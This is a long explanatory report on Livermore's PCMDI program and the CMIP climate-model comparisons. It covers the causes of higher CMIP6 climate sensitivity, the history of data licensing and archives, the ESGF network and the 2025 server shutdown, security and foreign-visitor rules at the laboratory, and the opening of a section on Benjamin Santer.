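Mark Zelinka of PCMDI led a study that applied this method to the new models. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2019) used the output available on 27 November 2019, which came from 27 models at 19 centres. The journal accepted it less than four weeks later. Such speed depends on common names and formats, which let one program read every centre's files.

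The climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9°C. Ten models exceeded 4.5°C, the top of the range that scientists had long considered likely. One of these was E3SM, from Zelinka's laboratory, which the paper cites as an example of a sensitive model that did not closely match observed warming.

To find the cause, the team first asked whether F or λ had changed more. They shifted F in one generation of models to match the average of the other, kept everything else the same and recalculated the sensitivities. The change in F accounted for about a fifth of the increase. The change in λ, tested the same way, accounted for about three fifths.

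They then split λ into parts using radiative kernels, which are tables showing how much the planet's energy balance changes with a small change in temperature, water vapour or surface brightness. They multiplied these figures by the changes in each model and treated clouds separately. The average effects of everything except clouds had hardly changed since CMIP5. The difference came mainly from low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. As the models warmed, these clouds shrank more or brightened less than in CMIP5, and so let in more sunlight.

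A plausible reason is that those clouds held more liquid water and less ice in the new models, even before any warming. Clouds in cold air can hold both. As the air warms, some of the ice gives way to liquid, which makes the clouds reflect more sunlight and slows the warming. The new models' clouds had less ice to lose, so they slowed the warming less. Some observations support the change to more liquid. Modellers may therefore have raised the sensitivity by making their clouds more realistic, but Zelinka and colleagues warned that improving the clouds might also have exposed errors elsewhere in the models that the old cloud errors had offset.

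The rise in the average was not statistically significant by the team's test (p = 0.16), but the wider spread was (p = 0.04). For these tests, the team averaged related models from the same centre, which left 19 data points. Flynn and Mauritsen's *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution in recent coupled model ensembles* examined 25 CMIP6 models and concluded that random sampling did not explain the shift. It found nearly the same range, 1.8 to 5.5°C, with five models above 5°C. High values persisted as more models were added. By the time E&E News published *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting*, Zelinka had counted at least 14 models above 4.5°C out of about 40.

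A high sensitivity is not necessarily an error, and scientists need evidence beyond the comparison to tell which models are wrong, such as past climates and the warming already observed. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence and put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.6 to 3.9°C. *The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections*, a briefing note from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, counts 17 models above that range. Twelve of them also exceed 4.7°C, the top of the review's wider "very likely" range. All 17 are below 5.7°C, the highest limit the review gave under different judgments about the evidence.

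In response, the IPCC used several kinds of evidence in its 2021 report to estimate climate sensitivity, giving a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Its main projections of global temperature no longer relied on the spread of the models alone. They combined the CMIP6 results with observed warming and the sensitivity estimate, which reduced the influence of the hottest models.

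### What agreement between models proves

The hot models were easy to notice because they differed from the rest, but a mistake that most models share is harder to spot. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues point out that climate models have some code and ideas in common, which is one source of shared mistakes. Ten models that agree may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent models would. Averaging the models from each centre, as Zelinka's team did, removes only part of the problem, because models from different centres can be related too.

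The collection of models depends on which modeling groups take part. Nobody selected the models to cover every reasonable way of building one, and statisticians call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Some scientists therefore treat the spread of the results as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, but they can't say how much larger the real uncertainty is.

The average of the models can also mislead. Suppose every model predicts a band of severe drying in the subtropics, but each at a slightly different latitude. In the average, one model's drying cancels another's rain, and the drying may almost disappear. Some researchers give more weight to models that match observations well and less to models that closely resemble others, but they disagree about how often to do this.

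Even a good match with observations is weaker evidence than it seems. Modellers adjust uncertain numbers in their code until the results look right. For example, they can correct the simulated planet's energy balance by changing how fast ice crystals fall. Two errors may then cancel each other, so that the model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Many of the "observations" also come partly from a weather model, which fills the gaps between measurements and may have the same faults as the climate models.

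### What CMIP has done to climate research

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues go further and doubt whether CMIP's influence has been good for climate science. They examined 280 papers based on CMIP5 results, published in six leading journals between 2012 and 2018. In 98 of these papers, researchers tried to explain why the models behaved as they did by comparing model outputs with each other, treating the models as black boxes. None of these researchers examined the details of the simplified rules for clouds, rain and other small-scale processes, although these rules cause many of the differences between models.

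The critics trace this to the open data. Someone who builds a model can change one rule and run it again to learn what the rule does, but someone who only downloads the files can't. As CMIP made the files easier to obtain, the number of users grew, and many of them had little contact with the builders. The critics think most of the resulting papers do little to help anyone improve a model. They also say that CMIP has favoured the largest and most complicated models over simpler ones that might be easier to understand, and that CMIP5 took so much time and computing that it delayed other research at the modelling centres.

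The sample is limited because the critics sorted the papers by title and abstract, and they admit that the sorting was partly subjective. Zelinka's study, which is too recent to be in the sample, supports the criticism but also partly answers it. Using only the output files, his team traced the higher sensitivities to low clouds outside the tropics and to how those clouds respond to the sea beneath them, but they could only suggest why the response had changed. Modelling groups in Britain and the United States, who could examine their own code, had seen similar changes in clouds when they revised their models. The comparison showed that the pattern extended across many models, and the builders could look for its causes.

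CMIP's planners accept part of the complaint. Dunne and colleagues write that the modelling centres bear most of the cost, while the credit goes to those who analyse the results. They also cite proposals to move routine projections for governments and planners from the research project to a permanent service. They judge that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the models and infrastructure to run one.

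## How did the data become open, and who holds them now?

Anyone can now download the CMIP6 simulations and generally use them for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the modelling groups. Before AMIP, hardly anyone outside a modelling group and its close collaborators could study its output. Livermore held the main archive for most of the years in between, but it shut down its data server in July 2025, and other laboratories in the United States and abroad now hold the files.

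### From registered projects to open licences

In the first model comparisons, scientists exchanged maps and diagrams, as Lennart Bengtsson, a former director of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, recalled at the anniversary meeting that Potter and colleagues describe. A map shows only what its author chose to draw, and other scientists can calculate very little from it.

In AMIP, the modeling groups sent their model output to Livermore on hard drives or over a network. PCMDI converted it all to one format and put it on a server. Only people with a registered research project could download the files. For AMIP's second phase, a panel reviewed 38 project proposals. CMIP1 and CMIP2 also limited the data to registered projects, according to Durack and colleagues.

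By the time CMIP3 began, climate scientists expected open data. In 2003 David Bader, PCMDI's new director, agreed that the program would collect and distribute the output. The modelling groups agreed to let anyone who registered download it, but PCMDI's *Important Information for Analysts and Authors* limited the data to non-commercial research and required users to submit their results for open publication without delaying them for commercial reasons. The UK Met Office added a licence that also required users to make all their results available for no more than the cost of delivery. A company's scientists could therefore study the simulations and publish their findings, but an insurer could not use the data to set its prices.

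Under CMIP5's original terms, users who promised to stick to non-commercial research and education could download everything. Everyone else could download only the output that the modelling groups had released for unrestricted use, about half of the data, according to PCMDI's *CMIP5*. More groups then lifted their limits. By August 2015 about three quarters of the models were unrestricted, and the revised terms of May 2020, PCMDI's *CMIP5* (2020), covered all of them. Durack and colleagues list the CMIP5 data as "open", which is true of the current terms but not the original ones.

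These limits came from the modelling groups, not from Livermore or the Department of Energy. In CMIP5, only the group that had produced a simulation could relax the limits on it. The groups also wanted every user to register, and for some years PCMDI, a program at a weapons laboratory, was solely responsible for keeping the register. Anyone who wanted to redistribute the data had to ask PCMDI for permission, record every user's contact details and send the records to PCMDI each quarter.

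Bryan Lawrence told CMIP's planners in *CMIP Licensing and Access Control* that the system was complex and expensive to maintain. Many institutes downloaded one copy and shared it internally, so an unknown number of "dark users" never registered and probably never saw the terms. The terms weren't legal documents, and Lawrence warned that British archives might be liable if someone misused the data. He proposed putting a licence inside every file and making the modelling centre, instead of the archive, responsible for defending it.

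CMIP6 put Creative Commons licences in its data files. These are standard texts that set out what anyone may do with a work without asking. The first version had a "ShareAlike" clause, which required people who adapted the data to release the result under the same licence. Groups could also forbid commercial use. The Met Office and its partners later dropped the ShareAlike clause because it was keeping, or was believed to be keeping, their data out of new products and services. *Licensing of Met Office, NERC and UM Partners*, a notice from the UK Earth System Model (UKESM) project, explains the decision.

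In October 2022 the CMIP Panel announced open access to CMIP6 under a licence that requires little more than credit, according to Earth System Science Data's *CMIP products' licence updated to CC BY 4.0* (2022). The licence still varies by model, and PCMDI's *CMIP6* tells users to check it.

### How much people used the archive

PCMDI published running totals for CMIP3. The earliest in this table, for January 2007, is from PCMDI's archived page *Other CMIPs*. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes.

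| Date | Held | Downloaded | Users and papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Over 35 terabytes | Over 337 terabytes | Not given | PCMDI |
| For the IPCC's 2007 report | 31 terabytes | Not given | More than 1,200 scientists, more than 300 papers | Potter and colleagues |
| July 2009 | Over 36 terabytes | Over 536 terabytes | More than 2,500 registered users, over 250 papers | PCMDI |
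| End of CMIP3, 2009 | 39 terabytes | 470 terabytes | Not given | Durack and colleagues |

By July 2009 users had downloaded the equivalent of the whole archive about 15 times.

The two download totals for 2009 differ. Durack and colleagues took theirs from papers published in 2007 and 2009. If downloads grew steadily between PCMDI's two counts, they passed 470 terabytes in about September 2008, so the lower figure is probably an earlier count. The numbers of papers also differ, perhaps because Potter's team published its count in 2011.

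Later download figures are harder to interpret. Livermore's computing website (LLNL) lists 40,000 users at 2,700 sites for ESGF, the network that has distributed the data since CMIP5, but doesn't date the figure. The dashboard that counts CMIP6 downloads covers nine of about 30 sites and excludes anyone who works from a copy at their own institute.

The German Climate Computing Centre has issued permanent identifiers for CMIP6 datasets since June 2018, so that researchers can cite the simulations they used. This was the modelling groups' main request after CMIP5, because they wanted credit for data that other people analysed. Durack and colleagues counted 2,727 identifiers and more than 6,700 citations.

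### How users report errors

Under the CMIP3 instructions, users were to check the list of known errors often, to avoid analysing "garbage". Anyone who found a new error wrote to the modelling group and copied Karl Taylor at PCMDI. PCMDI kept the list, and the modelling group could withdraw or replace its files. Durack and colleagues call the process slow, but it uncovered a model bug that led to the withdrawal of one centre's entire CMIP3 output.

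Registration was meant to let PCMDI know whom to warn about bad data, but according to Lawrence, nobody used the register for that.

The Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in Paris, one of the modelling centres, built the present error register after CMIP5. When a user reports an error in CMIP7 data, the modelling group has 14 days to confirm, change or reject the report. If the group does nothing, the report becomes public with a special flag, according to CMIP.

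A group that finds that its data are wrong must retract them and explain why in the register. It must also mark the dataset as retracted in ESGF's index, so that other sites know what to do with their copies. Any correction gets a new version number. CMIP recommends taking the faulty files offline, since someone might otherwise download them without seeing the warning.

Scientists have found errors in the inputs as well. In February 2026 CMIP told modelling groups that someone in the community had noticed a jump between the ozone data for the control run and the historical run. The discussion took place in one of PCMDI's public code repositories. The data's suppliers issued a new version with about 10 percent more ozone in the historical period. The leaders of the CMIP Panel then recommended that groups whose models take ozone as an input repeat the affected simulations if they could.

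### Why one archive became a risk

Up to and including CMIP3, the only complete archive was at Livermore, and its hardware sometimes failed. American laboratories had started to link their climate archives around 2000 in a network called the Earth System Grid, which helped distribute the CMIP3 data from late 2004. By 2008, however, CMIP5's planners had realized that even this network would be too small.

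In December 2008 PCMDI signed an agreement with the British Atmospheric Data Centre and the World Data Centre for Climate (part of the German Climate Computing Centre in Hamburg) to build and support ESGF. The two European centres already led the IPCC's data service, which keeps a long-term copy of simulations used in IPCC reports. Each of the three partners was to provide its own storage, and other sites soon joined, including ones in Australia and at NASA. At the height of CMIP5 the network had 30 active sites.

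Data pass through the network in four steps:

1. A modelling group puts its files on a data node, a server that stores them and lets people download them. The group may run the node itself or use another centre's.
2. Publishing software sends a description of each dataset to an index, which works like a library catalogue.
3. A few large sites copy most or all of the data. Their software searches for new files and fetches only those they don't have.
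4. A user searches the index and downloads the files from any site that has them.

Each site remains independent and has its own administrators, which makes the network hard to shut down but hard to run dependably. When planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, nobody expected money for a permanent operations team, so the sites formed a team from their own staff. In the first half of 2018 this team held five rehearsals, each with more data and more of the software than the last, before the first CMIP6 files arrived in May.

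Although the files had been copied, CMIP5 still had a weak point because every user needed authorisation from PCMDI. When PCMDI had a major hardware failure, Lawrence reports, other organisations took over the central services only through the "heroic efforts" of a few people. Nobody had funded an automatic backup. CMIP6 moved the terms of use into the files, which removed one of the main reasons for the central login.

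### Copying 7.3 petabytes in 2022

By 2021 the Livermore server held all of CMIP3, close to a petabyte of CMIP5 and about 90 percent of CMIP6. The next year BER, the program that pays for the American part of ESGF, asked for two more copies, one at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and the other at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. BER wanted the copies to make the network more reliable and to let scientists analyse the data on the large computers at those laboratories, according to *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024). The work was urgent because the service contract for Livermore's storage hardware was due to end on 30 September 2022.

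The team had to copy 7.3 petabytes, in about 29 million files, from Livermore to both Argonne and Oak Ridge. Livermore's file system could send only about 1.5 gigabytes per second, so each copy would have taken 58 days. Argonne and Oak Ridge could exchange data up to five times as fast, so the team sent each file from Livermore only once, to one of the two laboratories, which then passed it to the other.

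A script handled most of the work. It split the archive into 2,291 parts, tracked each part in a database and retried failed transfers. When Argonne closed for maintenance, the script sent files to Oak Ridge instead. Before and after sending each file, the transfer software calculated a checksum, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. If the two codes differed, the software sent the file again.

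The copying took 77 days, from 15 February to 3 May 2022. The most persistent failures came from a misconfigured file system at Livermore. After that first copy, an automatic task checked for new datasets every day and copied them to both laboratories. So both of these American sites had most of the data on Livermore's server three years before Livermore closed it.

### The shutdown in 2025

In spring 2025 CMIP announced that Livermore would shut down its server in May because its hardware was nearing the end of its life. The laboratory would stop publishing new data on 7 April, and the rest of the archive would go to Oak Ridge and Argonne. CMIP promised that no data would be lost. According to CMIP, Livermore shut the server down on 29 July, about two months late.

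The hardware explanation is credible, since the storage was already near the end of a service contract in 2022, but it doesn't explain why Livermore got no new machines to replace the old ones. Oak Ridge has also taken over leadership of the American part of ESGF, which the three laboratories run together. Livermore describes ESGF as a collaboration it "formerly led", although one of its groups still helps manage the software.

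All of ESGF also stopped accepting new CMIP6 simulations on 7 April, but CMIP gave a different reason, which was to save scarce staff and money for CMIP7. Groups with similar simulations could still publish them in a follow-on project, CMIP6Plus.

Search was probably the biggest problem for users. ESGF was replacing its index software at the same time, and from 28 May 2025 the American sites used one index while the European and Australian sites used another. Neither covered everything, so ESGF advised people who could not find a dataset in one index to try the other. A scientist who didn't know to check both could easily conclude that a modelling group had never run an experiment. CMIP also warned that some services might break or disappear during the change.

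The table separates what ended from what continued:

| Function | After the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Storing the CMIP6 files | Continues at Oak Ridge, Argonne and sites abroad |
| Downloading from Livermore's server, or publishing through it | Ended |
| Livermore's search page | Still on CMIP's list of search pages in October 2025 |
| Searching the whole archive at once | Disrupted from May 2025 |
| Finding CMIP3 and CMIP5 data | Harder: CMIP is keeping the data but has no plans to add them to the new indexes, so users may need to go to the British or German archives |
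| Reporting errors | Continues through the register built in Paris |
| Converting model output | Continues with CMOR, which had a new version in May 2026 |

Livermore's users lost a convenient source of data and, for a time, a reliable way to find out what data existed. The least disrupted services were those that other institutions already ran or that consisted of freely available software.

### The CMIP office and the new network

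The European Space Agency has hosted CMIP's project office since 2022, according to CORDEX, a related project that coordinates regional climate modelling. The office tells modelling groups which forcing files are ready, warns them about errors, arranges help sessions, collects their questions and feedback, and passes on news from ESGF's developers. PCMDI did much of this coordination in the early comparisons. The office does not store the simulations or run ESGF. In 2025, CMIP used the office, which is in England, to announce Livermore's shutdown and tell groups what to do about it.

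ESGF's new system was repeatedly delayed. In spring 2025 it was due that July, and CMIP later hoped for August. The date then moved to 11 May 2026 and again to 1 June. On 4 June 2026 the office told modelling groups that the system was ready for CMIP7 data. By then searching had been divided for a year, although ESGF had said this would last a "short period".

The new system still has two indexes, east and west, but this time the developers designed them to stay synchronised. ESGF (2025) presented a plan in which a message queue passes changes between them. *ESGF Next Generation* (OSGeo, 2026), the summary of a September conference talk, lists consistency and reliability among the benefits. The publishing software now also checks every file automatically, and ESGF may remove data from the catalogue if someone bypassed the checks.

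The organisers' estimates of how much data CMIP7 will produce differ widely. In August 2025 ESGF expected about 100 petabytes, whereas Dingley and colleagues expect "more than" five. CMIP6 produced more than three times the lower figure and about a sixth of the higher one. ESGF's managers need to know which estimate is closer when they buy storage.

Researchers were already presenting CMIP7 results in November 2026, but they had little time to use the data. CLIVAR, a WCRP project on the ocean's role in climate, plans a three-day workshop in January 2027 in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo. Participants will analyse whatever CMIP7 simulations are available by then and hope to produce papers before an IPCC deadline on 15 March.

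Besides the delay to ESGF, some forcing files for the simulations of future climate were not ready until April 2026. That month, researchers who model the impacts of climate change asked the modelling groups for direct access to finished historical runs, so they could start work before the rest of the data arrived.

### Copies outside the United States

Oak Ridge and Argonne, like Livermore, belong to the Department of Energy. Keeping copies at both protects the data if one site fails, but the department could still restrict access to both. Schwägerl (2026) reports in *Why Germany Is Building an Ark for U.S. Climate Data* that some scientists in Germany fear the Trump administration might meddle with American climate data and are preparing to transfer large amounts of the data to repositories in Hamburg.

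CMIP data are better protected than most because European centres have kept copies since CMIP5, but the protection is incomplete. On 21 August 2025, three weeks after Livermore's server closed, ESGF counted more than 16.1 petabytes of CMIP6 data, or more than 27 including copies. If every file had been held at at least two sites, the total would have been more than 32 petabytes. So unless the count missed some copies, roughly 30 percent or more of the CMIP6 data existed at only one ESGF site. The total doesn't show how much of that was in the United States. CMIP5 is better covered, with 1.5 petabytes of data and more than 5 including copies.

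## What kept the program separate from weapons work?

PCMDI stayed separate from weapons work because a civilian office paid for most of the program, international panels chose the experiments, and climate model output seldom needs to be secret. But Livermore employed the staff and controlled the site and the servers, and Congress could decide which foreigners were allowed in. Congress imposed a ban in 1999 that may have affected some of the program's foreign users, and a narrower one that began in April 2025.

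### A civilian sponsor and a weapons contract

On a page archived in 2013, PCMDI named two programs within BER, its civilian sponsor, as its primary funders, one for regional and global climate modelling and one for atmospheric research. By April 2022, PCMDI named only the modelling program. A sponsor can set a program's goals, and BER also had a say in where the data were kept. In 2022 it asked for copies of the CMIP archive to be kept at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Neither is a weapons laboratory, though both did some classified research in the late 1990s, according to the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999).

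The climate work nevertheless came under the weapons laboratory's contract. Dean Williams of Livermore chaired ESGF's December 2015 conference. Its report, *5th Annual Earth System Grid Federation* (Williams, 2016), has report numbers from both the Office of Science and Livermore, and gives the number of the contract that covered the work. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *6th Annual Earth System Grid Federation Face-to-Face Conference Report* (2017), a company operates Livermore for NNSA under that contract. The Office of Science could therefore choose and pay for the work, but the people who did it at Livermore worked for NNSA's contractor and under the laboratory's security rules.

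ESGF had more sponsors than PCMDI did. The U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet *The Earth System Grid Federation* lists three other American agencies (NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the National Science Foundation) and institutions in Germany, Australia and Britain as co-funders. Williams chaired the network's executive committee with a co-chair from the German Climate Computing Centre. Europe, Australia and NASA also had seats on the steering committee. To redirect the network to other purposes, Livermore would have had to persuade partners who paid for their own servers.

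### Who chose the experiments

Livermore did not have the authority to decide what CMIP would simulate. A WCRP steering group set up the first CMIP Panel in the 1990s to plan the science, while PCMDI agreed to store the output. Representatives of the modelling centres formally endorsed CMIP3 in October 2003, according to Durack and colleagues, and the WCRP's working group on coupled models approved the design of CMIP5 in 2008. According to CMIP, the panel and its counterpart for data systems now work under a WCRP project that coordinates modelling and observations.

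CMIP6 had a more formal procedure for adding experiments:

1. The planners first asked the modelling groups whether they wanted another phase at all.
2. In April 2014 the CMIP Panel invited anyone in the field to propose specialised projects, each with its own experiments on a subject such as clouds or ice sheets.
3. Reviewers assessed the revised proposals in mid-2015, giving priority to those that addressed the WCRP's main research questions.
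4. The panel could approve a project only if at least eight modelling groups committed themselves to running its experiments.
5. A group that ran the core experiments could then join all of the specialised projects, some of them or none.

The fourth step limited how much any one institution could add to CMIP. PCMDI does not build a climate model, and E3SM, the model led from Livermore, counts as a single group. To add a new project, anyone at the laboratory would have needed at least seven outside groups. The fifth step was a response to complaints about CMIP5, in which groups had felt obliged to run everything. Durack and colleagues call participation in CMIP6 "totally elective".

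The subjects of the projects give little sign of a weapons interest. CMIP6 eventually had 22 projects, including the core experiments, on subjects from monsoons to the climates of the distant past. The projects on volcanic eruptions and on deliberate interventions in the climate are probably the closest to weapons research. None of the 22 is about nuclear war, although Livermore's modellers had studied nuclear winter in the 1980s. Weapons scientists can still use the results, because anyone can download them.

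PCMDI had more influence over the data than over the experiments. It helped settle the early lists of variables, but for CMIP6 a British data centre led a much wider consultation. In 2022 PCMDI still described itself as leading the infrastructure panel, which maintains the standards and policies for sharing data.

The panels could approve an experiment, but they had no authority over the laboratory and could not make Livermore replace an old server or admit a visitor.

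### Unclassified science and the review of papers

Unclassified research is normal at a weapons laboratory. In 1999 a National Academies committee put its share of the work at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia at perhaps 70 to 75 percent. The committee argued that spies mainly want detailed weapon designs and the practical knowledge to build them. A laboratory could guard those closely and leave the underlying science open, much as a chip manufacturer publishes research on materials but keeps its production methods secret.

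Climate modelling fits this description well. It shares numerical methods with weapons design, but those methods are in the open literature, and climate simulations reveal nothing about warheads. CMIP's output also loses much of its value if outsiders can't see it. The committee had not collectively seen the classified assessments of espionage, so it could not judge how large the risks were, but its distinction between designs and basic science doesn't depend on their size.

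Unclassified information can still be restricted. In 1999 the Department of Energy issued new guidance on "exports" of unclassified information, which could include a conversation with a foreign scientist. Such rules were more likely to affect this program than most, because it exchanged software and advice with foreign modelling groups every week.

Livermore also reviews its staff's papers and software before release. Its reports have a laboratory number and a standard notice that the authors' opinions are not necessarily those of the government or the laboratory's operator. Readers can't tell from the number or the notice whether a reviewer asked for changes, so they can't use either to judge how much the review affected PCMDI.

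A journal accepted the study of the hot CMIP6 models by Mark Zelinka and his colleagues within four weeks of the date of its data, so if Livermore reviewed that version, it must have done so quickly. Zelinka and his colleagues were also free to point out a weakness in E3SM, their own laboratory's model. This is only one paper, though, and its subject is of little interest to weapons designers.

### Foreign visitors and the ban of 1999

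Foreign scientists came to the weapons laboratories in large numbers in the 1990s. The three laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term guests in 1998, according to the National Academies, and laboratory staff made nearly as many official trips abroad. About 1,824 of the visitors and guests were from "sensitive" countries, which the United States regards as security or proliferation risks. A Los Alamos document of May 1998 listed China, India, Israel, Russia and Taiwan among these countries, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1999).

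The following year, allegations that China had stolen nuclear secrets turned Congress against these visits. Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (1999) describes several bills to restrict or stop them, which Energy Secretary Bill Richardson severely criticised. Livermore issued a policy on hosting foreign visitors that May. In October Congress passed a law that temporarily banned visitors from sensitive countries and required a background check on any citizen or agent of such a country before the laboratories admitted that person to a non-public area. The background check requirement appears in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*.

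Little evidence linked visiting scientists to espionage. A working group on the department's program for foreign visitors knew of no visitor or guest researcher who had committed espionage, but it did know of employees with security clearances who had compromised secrets, according to a copy of its findings kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The National Academies found that none of the recent espionage studies it knew of had traced a loss to scientific exchange.

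The ban on visits lasted from November 1999 until 12 October 2000. According to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000), it also prohibited contact with laboratory scientists and the use of laboratory computers, including unclassified ones. The government granted few waivers, and the ban disrupted normal contact between American scientists and their foreign colleagues.

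At the time, PCMDI distributed AMIP and CMIP data from its own server at Livermore. A strict reading of the ban could have stopped a Chinese or Russian scientist from downloading a file or writing to PCMDI for help. No such case has come to light. The comparisons continued, and in May 2000, during the ban, the organisers announced CMIP2+, for which some groups supplied much more of their output. The ban may still have kept individual scientists away, but any effect on PCMDI is conjecture.

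### The ban since April 2025

The background checks remained after the ban ended, and in December 2024 Congress added a new ban to the same law. Section 3112 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 applies to citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. It is narrower than the 1999 ban in most respects:

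| | 1999 to 2000 | Since 15 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Citizens and agents of all sensitive countries | Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Places | The three weapons laboratories | Non-public areas there that directly support NNSA's work, and similar areas at weapons plants and naval nuclear sites |
| Using laboratory computers | Prohibited | Not covered |
| Contact with laboratory scientists | Prohibited | Not covered |
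| End | 12 October 2000 | No end date |

The Secretary of Energy can make an exception for an individual, but must notify Congress at least 30 days before the visit and certify that it is in the interest of national security and will reveal no classified information. The department must also have consulted other agencies and found no undisclosed links to foreign military or intelligence organisations. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can still work at Livermore. People involved in certain nuclear inspections and in exchanges under non-proliferation and counterterrorism agreements are also exempt. According to AIP, the Biden administration objected to an earlier version because it would limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on non-proliferation.

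Another exception, which matters more to PCMDI, lets the department admit anyone to a place that is "not directly associated with or directly funded to perform" NNSA's mission. PCMDI's offices would seem to qualify because its main sponsor is BER. But the law applies to places, so an office could lose the exemption if it were part of a facility that also did NNSA's work. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that a statement accompanying the bill allows the department to divide up mixed facilities. Its example was the National Ignition Facility, which supports both weapons work and basic research. The department therefore has some discretion over where a climate scientist from Beijing may go.

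The law does not prevent Chinese groups from contributing to CMIP. They can run their models at home and don't have to publish the results on an American server. The ban also doesn't cover downloads, emails or video calls. Williams names Beijing Normal University among the institutions that helped develop and run the data network, ESGF, and three of the 90 people at the 2015 conference came from China. The conference was in Monterey, California, and the next one was planned for Washington, so nobody needed permission to enter the laboratory to attend.

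Long visits are more likely to be blocked. A Chinese modeller who wanted to run simulations at Livermore, as AMIP participants once could, would need to pass the department's screening, and the department would have to decide that the ban did not cover the rooms. This is based on the wording of the law, which Livermore may apply more strictly or more loosely.

The ban took effect eight days after Livermore stopped publishing new CMIP data, but CMIP attributed the server's closure to ageing hardware. Moving PCMDI to a civilian laboratory would not necessarily have protected it from such rules. Ambrose reports that Senator Marco Rubio had proposed a similar ban for all 17 of the department's laboratories. Congress rejected that version but revised the screening of foreign visitors at all of them. In February 2025 a U.S. Senate committee held a hearing on foreign nationals throughout the laboratory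 system, published as *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*.

### Network failures and the 2015 security incident

PCMDI's remote users still depended on computers at Livermore. In October 2013, after data servers at the laboratory shut down, European centres temporarily took over ESGF's central services. The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) provided security information for the data nodes, and the British Atmospheric Data Centre managed user accounts. Institutes in France and Sweden also helped. DKRZ's notice, *Assistance after temporary server shutdown in the USA* (2013), gives no cause for the shutdown. The cause may have been the hardware failure that Bryan Lawrence described to CMIP's planners.

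A much longer interruption began in June 2015. On 16 June a Swedish supercomputer centre withdrew its ESGF server because of a "security incident" (Dwarakanath 2015, *Swedish datanode esg-dn1.nsc.liu.se down till further notice*). The next day the British data centre announced that its ESGF servers were offline while it investigated a problem (CEDA 2015). On 18 June Williams wrote from Livermore that the whole network would close for an overhaul to protect the data, and that users would have no access for three or four weeks (passed on by the forum moderator strandwg 2015, *Notice to the Community*).

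The network was down for more than half a year, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2016 Earth System Grid Federation Annual Report*. The outage cut scientists off from the main source of CMIP5 data. Livermore still offered the older CMIP3 simulations through a separate service, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research distributed its own CMIP5 output through its website.

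None of these notices explains how the incident happened or mentions a connection with weapons computers. The first came from Sweden, so the trouble may not have started at Livermore. The sites used the same software, which may be why the network's managers closed all of them. The incident alone is therefore poor evidence that a weapons laboratory makes a bad host for public data, since a network of universities could have had the same problem.

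The response did give Livermore a larger formal role. At the conference in December 2015, the organisers announced compulsory security scans of ESGF software. Williams includes a draft security plan under which NASA's climate computing centre would review each major release before the network's sites installed it. The centre's staff, who had to be independent of the programmers who wrote the software, would install it on a test system, scan the code automatically, look for known vulnerabilities and test it by hand. The individual sites would do a smaller review of minor releases.

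The draft was inconsistent about who had final authority to certify a release. One part made this "solely the responsibility" of the ESGF team at Livermore, and another assigned it to the network's international executive committee. The review covered the security of the software, not the scientific content of the simulations. The plan also applied security controls from an American federal law to the whole network, including its foreign sites.

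Under the plan, each site, whether a weapons laboratory or a university, was also to isolate its ESGF system and, where feasible, store the published climate data separately from its other data, preferably on dedicated hardware. The ESGF software was to have read-only access to files it did not need to change. These measures would make it harder for an intruder who broke into the public server to reach anything else.

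### Where climate and weapons work met

Livermore's 1996 article on its climate research described programming expertise passing both ways between the climate modellers and the laboratory's other programs, including weapons simulation. That doesn't show that Livermore ever took staff or computer time away from PCMDI for weapons work.

Open research also helps a weapons laboratory recruit. The National Academies explained that the three laboratories attracted good scientists by letting them do open work related to the skills needed for classified research. Few leading researchers want to spend their whole careers "behind the fence", and the laboratories needed such people to maintain the stockpile without nuclear tests. The committee described open research in general and did not mention PCMDI. But a well-known climate program probably makes Livermore a more attractive employer, which benefits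 the weapons program even if the climate scientists never do classified work. Someone who objects to helping a weapons laboratory recruit would still object despite the climate program's separate funding and public data.

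## Have outsiders trusted the program's science?

The best-documented attacks on PCMDI's science all involve Benjamin Santer, who joined the program in 1992 and studied the causes of climate change there for nearly three decades. In 1996 critics accused him of improperly editing an IPCC chapter. In 2008 a blogger accused him of withholding data. In 2025 the Department of Energy cited his research to support the opposite of what he had found. The critics attacked his findings, editing and manners, but none of them is known to have argued that a weapons laboratory couldn't be trusted with climate science. These disputes are weaker evidence of whether outsiders trusted the rest of PCMDI's work, such as its data standards, which were rarely controversial.

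### How scientists look for a human fingerprint

Santer specialises in telling human causes of climate change from natural ones. Average surface temperature is a poor guide, because a brighter sun and more carbon dioxide can both raise it. But carbon dioxide warms the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cools the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would tend to warm both. Scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint. In Carbon Brief's *Prof Ben Santer*, an interview from early 2026, he credits the modeller Suki Manabe with predicting the carbon dioxide fingerprint in 1967.

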